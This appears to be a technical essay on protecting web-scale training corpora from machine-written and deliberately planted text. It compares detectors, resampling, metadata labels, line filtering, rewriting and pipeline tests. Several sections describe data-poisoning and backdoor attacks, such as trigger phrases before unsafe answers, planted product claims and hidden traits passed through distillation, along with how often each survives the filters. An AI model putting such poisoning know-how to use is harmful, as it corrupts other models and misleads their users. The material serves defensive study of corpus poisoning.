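Suppose a page has a 60% chance of being ordinary machine text and a 0.1% chance of being planted. Count the harm of losing a human page as 1, of keeping a machine page as 0.2, and of keeping a planted page as 20. The expected harm of keeping the page is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.14, and that of deleting it is about 0.4, so the builder should keep it. A 0.1% chance of planting would justify deletion by itself only if a planted page did about 1,000 times as much harm as losing a human one.

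The rule also assumes that each page does a fixed amount of harm. If an attack needs about 250 planted documents to work, the benefit of deleting one depends on how many others remain. The value of h varies too. If a page in a scarce dialect is worth five ordinary pages, the threshold for ordinary machine text rises from 83% to 96%.

### From a detector's score to a probability

A detector's score depends partly on the mix of texts it was trained on, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that a page is 87% likely to be machine-written. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained detectors on a benchmark in which only 29% of the texts were human-written. This biased the scores towards "machine", so the best cut-off was 0.8674 instead of 0.5.

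If the score is an accurate probability for that benchmark, 0.8674 means odds of 6.5 to 1 that a model wrote the text. Machine-written texts already outnumbered human ones by 2.4 to 1 in the benchmark, so the wording of this text multiplied the odds by only about 2.7. In a crawl where a third of the pages are machine-written, the same wording gives a probability of 57%. The probability falls to 23% if a tenth of the pages are machine-written, and to under 3% if one in a hundred are. All three probabilities are below the 83% threshold.

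Neural detectors tend to be overconfident. A common correction, which Drayson and colleagues used, is to divide the detector's raw output by a number T, fitted on labelled text, before converting it to a score. With T = 2, a raw output of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The correction is reliable only for text like the labelled examples. Drayson and colleagues' best detector was 94.8% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86.1% accurate on new subjects and text from an unfamiliar model. Even a perfectly calibrated score would give only the probability that a model wrote the page, not the probability that somebody planted it.

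### Resampling by detector score

Drayson and colleagues use the score to decide how often a text appears in training. If q is the detector's probability that a model wrote a text, the text gets the weight

w = (1 − q)^b / (the sum of (1 − q)^b over all texts)

The exponent b is at least 1 and corrects for the detector's bias towards classifying text as machine-written. The researchers then draw 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contains, with replacement, and use no text more than ten times.

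In a pool with equal numbers of texts at q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, setting b = 1 would give an average of 2.7, 1.5 and 0.3 copies, and b = 2 would give 3.4, 1.1 and 0.04. With b = 1, a human page that the detector wrongly scores at 0.9 still has about a one in four chance of appearing at least once, whereas deletion would remove it.

The team tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and SmolLM2, with 360 million. They fine-tuned each model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it the first 256 tokens of each passage and had it write the next 256. These continuations became training text for the next generation, up to generation 9. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, GPT-2's perplexity on real articles rose from about 29 to more than 44 with every method of choosing words.

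The researchers then mixed human text back in and hid which passages were human. The table shows how much resampling lowered the final model's perplexity compared with training on the whole mixture.

| Model and method of choosing words | One third human | One third human, with older generations' output | Half human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 7.3% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-2, from all tokens | 7.4% | 6.5% | 25.7% |
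| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2, favouring likely tokens | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

When half the text was human-written, resampling prevented the decline and beat a simulated perfect detector that removed every machine-written passage. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text has value. Some of the gain may come from more training, since resampling this mixture draws three texts for every human text available, while the perfect detector leaves one. However, when GPT-2 sampled from all tokens, resampling raised a measure of how much its outputs repeated one another by 21% to 37%.

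These experiments are weak evidence about pretraining. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, which had already learned English and many facts from other text, so they can't show whether rare knowledge would disappear from a model trained from scratch. Both models are also tiny by current standards. The researchers acknowledge both limits and cite work suggesting that collapse is worse in larger models, which would make resampling more useful, though this remains untested.

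Resampling could worsen the problem of planted text. A human-written propaganda article should get a low score for machine authorship, and the method could then repeat it up to ten times.

### Labelling pages during training

Labelling keeps every page and gives the model information about it, which models usually lack. *The SMeL Test*, a 2025 benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models read documents from many sources without metadata, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial style. An adversary can imitate a source's style much more easily than its web address.

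In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. The model was trained to predict the page but not the label. The last 10% used plain pages so that the model would also work without labels. When a model was trained with labels throughout, its score on the harder school science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8% when it was tested without them.

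A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of text labelled with its web addresses averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training gave 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The gain is small, but the addresses are already in the crawl, so they don't have to be collected. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but saw gains at four model sizes and on three corpora. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the label helps mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

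The label also changes what the model writes. On common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

A builder could label documents with FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, topics or formats instead of URLs. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares these options and reports that adding the URL made training perplexity fall faster. That is weak evidence of a better model, since Gao and colleagues found that perplexity on unseen text didn't track test scores.

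Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model rate documents for style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency, then put a label from "low" to "high" before each one. In one run they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average score rose from 43.1% to 48.7%, mostly through gains in those two subjects. The unlabelled model had the same choice of prompts, so the gain doesn't come from prompting alone. But a planted article with clear prose and plausible facts would probably get a "high" label, and a user who asked for high-quality answers would be asking for text like it.

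*Safety Pretraining* (2025) labels unsafe passages by inserting a warning marker at random positions, equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never adds it to safe passages. When the trained model later wrote an answer, the decoding program could avoid continuations in which the marker was likely. A developer could mark suspected machine-written or planted text in the same way, but would have to find it first.

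#### Do models discount text with a warning?

Labels work as a defence only if the model learns less from text marked as unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then trained the model on definitions of those strings and on questions and answers about the people. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. They then fine-tuned the model on new definitions, all correct, with no questions.

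The model learned more from the new definitions with the reliable tag, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The difference was small, appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters, and shrank as the tags became less accurate. The model also partly learned the false definitions. In one test it learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

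Their results also show how labels could help an adversary. When the tags were mostly accurate, the model relied more on false definitions tagged reliable than on true ones tagged unreliable. If a builder labels pages by website, a model may therefore rely more on a comment planted on a respected site because of the site's label.

Explicit warnings don't reliably stop a model from believing false text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on documents containing false claims, adding either a short disclaimer or a longer preamble listing what was false. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still made the models more likely to believe the claims. The warnings clearly weakened this effect only for egregious claims. Another version of the experiment suggests that a model doesn't absorb a claim if it treats the text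 as pretence, but developers have no simple way to make a model do that across a whole crawl.

Labelling suits ordinary machine-written text better than planted text. If the builder labels a human-written page by mistake, the page still stays in the corpus. But a planted claim may influence the model even if the builder labels it correctly.

### Removing lines instead of pages

A page may contain a good article and a bad footer, and filters that score whole pages have to keep or discard both. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model generated its own labels for bad lines, 547 in all. The researchers checked these, dropped labels that mostly covered good text, and grouped the rest into eight categories, such as formatting errors, advertising, and navigation menus. This left 86% of the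 lines classed as clean. Two people agreed with the model's split between clean and unclean lines at an average kappa of 0.73.

The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Because most lines were clean, they expected the classifier to be overconfident about clean ones. They corrected its scores with Platt scaling, which uses labelled test data to fit a simple curve that brings the scores closer to the observed frequencies. Deleting lines that scored below 0.5 removed 8% of the data, and raising the threshold to 0.9 removed 25%.

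They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times on each version. Models trained on either filtered version reached the unfiltered model's best HellaSwag score about 6,000 steps earlier in a run of about 19,000. The speedup is useful, but it was measured on only one test and one small model. The researchers left a comparison with deleting the same amount of text at random for later work.

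Line filtering loses less good text when it makes a mistake. If a suspect comment makes up a twentieth of a page, wrongly deleting only the comment loses 0.05 of a page instead of the whole page. With m = 20, this lowers the level of suspicion that justifies deletion from about 5% to 0.25%.

But this classifier detects bad formatting and stray fragments much better than persuasion, so it would be little help in finding a fluent planted comment. It labelled 25% of advertising lines as clean, and one of its highest-scoring lines was a customer's sentence praising a shirt.

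### Rewriting pages

Corpus builders can also have a language model rephrase each page to get cleaner training text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC. Rephrasing removes some kinds of poison too. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed all of Dolma 3's quality filters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what poison remained.

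| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger phrase | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger phrase before an unsafe answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The unsafe answers survived in 70.0% of pages, but this kind of backdoor also needs the trigger. Rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so it keeps claims but removes odd strings that add nothing to the meaning.

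Rewriting, combined with ordinary filters, could defeat an attack that relies on odd text. If 394 of 10,000 planted comments survived the filters, rewriting would leave the random characters in only about five, but the claim in about 257. How much those 257 would matter in a large corpus is unknown.

Rewriting may also give a planted claim more authority by turning a reader's comment into an encyclopedic paragraph, which removes the clue that the claim was one stranger's opinion. Graf and colleagues didn't train models on the rewritten text, so this effect is untested. Rewriting every page would replace human writing with machine text and lose the dialects and odd phrasing that filters already remove too often. If hidden preferences can pass between models through paraphrases, models trained on the corpus could also pick up those of the rewriting model.

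### Comments, open forms and earlier crawls

Graf and colleagues propose three defences that don't depend on writing style, but they tested none of them. One is to separate readers' comments from the main text during extraction, then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. The comment under the bicycle wheel article would then no longer pass the filter just because the article scored well.

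Teaching the extraction program to recognise and remove comments on WordPress blogs would cover most of the exposure. In their larger scan, Graf and colleagues found that WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments and 79% of the pages where visitors could post without an account. This would also remove genuine comments, such as a reader's warning that an article gives the wrong spoke length.

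The builder could also flag every page that accepts anonymous posts and give it less weight. By the researchers' figures, such pages are about 0.8% of all crawled pages, so this would affect little of the corpus. The flag can rely only on what is visible in the saved page, and it does nothing about adversaries who open accounts or run their own sites.

Comparing a page across crawls would show what has changed. If the wheel article is identical in 2021 and 2026 but three comments have appeared beneath it, the builder can keep the 2021 copy or check only the new text. The comparison could also reveal that a lapsed domain's new owner has replaced everything on the site. But most changes are harmless, and a page that the crawler first visited after the text was planted has no earlier copy to compare. Dolma 3 instead keeps the latest copy of near-duplicate pages, which favours the version with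 the new comments.

Website owners can reduce the risk at its source by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and removing repetitive comments. WordPress could protect many sites at once by changing its default settings, which let visitors comment without an account in Graf and colleagues' test installation.

### Testing what a dataset teaches

A builder can also judge a group of pages by its effect on a model. The simplest way is to train two small models, one with the suspect pages and one without, and compare their answers to the same questions. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four multi-GPU machines, which is practical for checking a few suspicious sources. But the builder has to know what to ask, since questions about aircraft makers won't reveal a campaign about vaccines.

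Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to remove that requirement for traits that a teacher model passes on through its output. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes separate copies of one base model on datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks, and records how each copy's weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights of every copy in much the same way, while the changes from learning skills should vary with the task.

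Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. STIFLE divides each average by its variance. The trait's variance is 0.02 and the skill's is 10.7, so the results are 50 and 0.56, and the combined direction now points almost entirely towards the trait. In the full method, the calculation is

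direction = S⁻¹ × average change

where S is the matrix of variances and covariances of the changes across datasets.

Egan and colleagues tested this method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that they instructed to love a particular animal. This teacher model wrote datasets for ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals, code and news summaries, and the researchers removed every reference to the animal. For each task they tested, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine. Subtracting a suitable amount of that direction from the fine-tuned model removed the preference without reducing performance on the task. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could identify the trait without knowing what to look for.

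STIFLE is still far from a usable filter for a web corpus. It needs several datasets from one teacher, and a builder who could sort crawled pages by author would already have solved much of the problem. The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. The researchers tested only animal preferences in one model with a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and they leave backdoors for later work. A more realistic use would be checking the synthetic part of a corpus, where the builder knows which model wrote what, but the test copies would still need to share the writing model's original weights.

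*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a method for filtering datasets of captioned images by looking for patterns that many examples share. The method adjusts how much it removes without knowing how much of the dataset is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 set-ups and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. It also deleted good examples from unpoisoned datasets, since honest examples share patterns too. A version for text would probably have the same problem as deduplication by meaning, which can't tell a planted campaign from many honest accounts of the same fault.

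### Testing a pipeline with planted documents

A builder can test its own pipeline by planting test documents in a private copy of raw crawled pages and counting how many remain after each stage. Graf and colleagues tested Dolma 3's pipeline this way for comments, but the method also works for whole pages, rewritten text and entire campaigns.

Each test document needs an identifier so that the builder can find it again. The identifier should be in a separate record, because a mark inside the text could trigger a filter. The builder also has to check that the planted text survives, since extraction may keep the page but drop the comment containing it. After a rewriting step, the builder has to search for the claim instead of the original words. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to do this.

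Every test document also needs a matched human page, preferably from before ChatGPT, with the same language, subject, format and approximate length. For a planted comment, the best match is the same page with its original comment. Without this comparison, a pipeline that deletes nearly everything looks like an excellent defence. Suppose a builder gets these results:

| Stage | Planted documents left | Matched human pages left | Planted share of survivors |
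|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Rules and deduplication | 1,900 | 1,700 | 53% |
| Quality classifier | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |
| AI-text detector | 300 | 760 | 28% |

The rules and the quality classifier removed half of the planted documents but 60% of the human pages, so the planted share rose. Only the detector removed a much larger share of the planted text than of the human writing. A builder who saw only the left-hand column might have credited the quality classifier with much of the defence.

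The human pages should include separate groups for writers who lose the most to filtering, such as bilingual shop owners and dialect speakers, because an overall average would hide their losses. The builder should also group the planted documents, putting some campaigns on a single site and spreading others over hundreds, because deduplication and whole-site tests compare pages with one another.

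If none of n independent test documents survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For fewer than 250 of 100,000 planted documents to survive, the rate must be below 0.25%, so the builder would need at least 1,200 test documents with no survivors. With only 100 test documents and no survivors, the rate could still be about 3%, or 3,000 of the planted documents.

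Adversaries can also check their text against public filters and revise it, so the builder should test revised versions too. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using the filters' results, and survival didn't rise significantly. Whole articles could behave differently, because that result covers comments in one pipeline, where the surrounding page largely determines whether a comment survives. If the builder changes a filter after seeing the results, the next test needs new documents, because the filter may now be tuned to the old ones. The builder should also keep the private copy out of the training data, or the test would poison the corpus.
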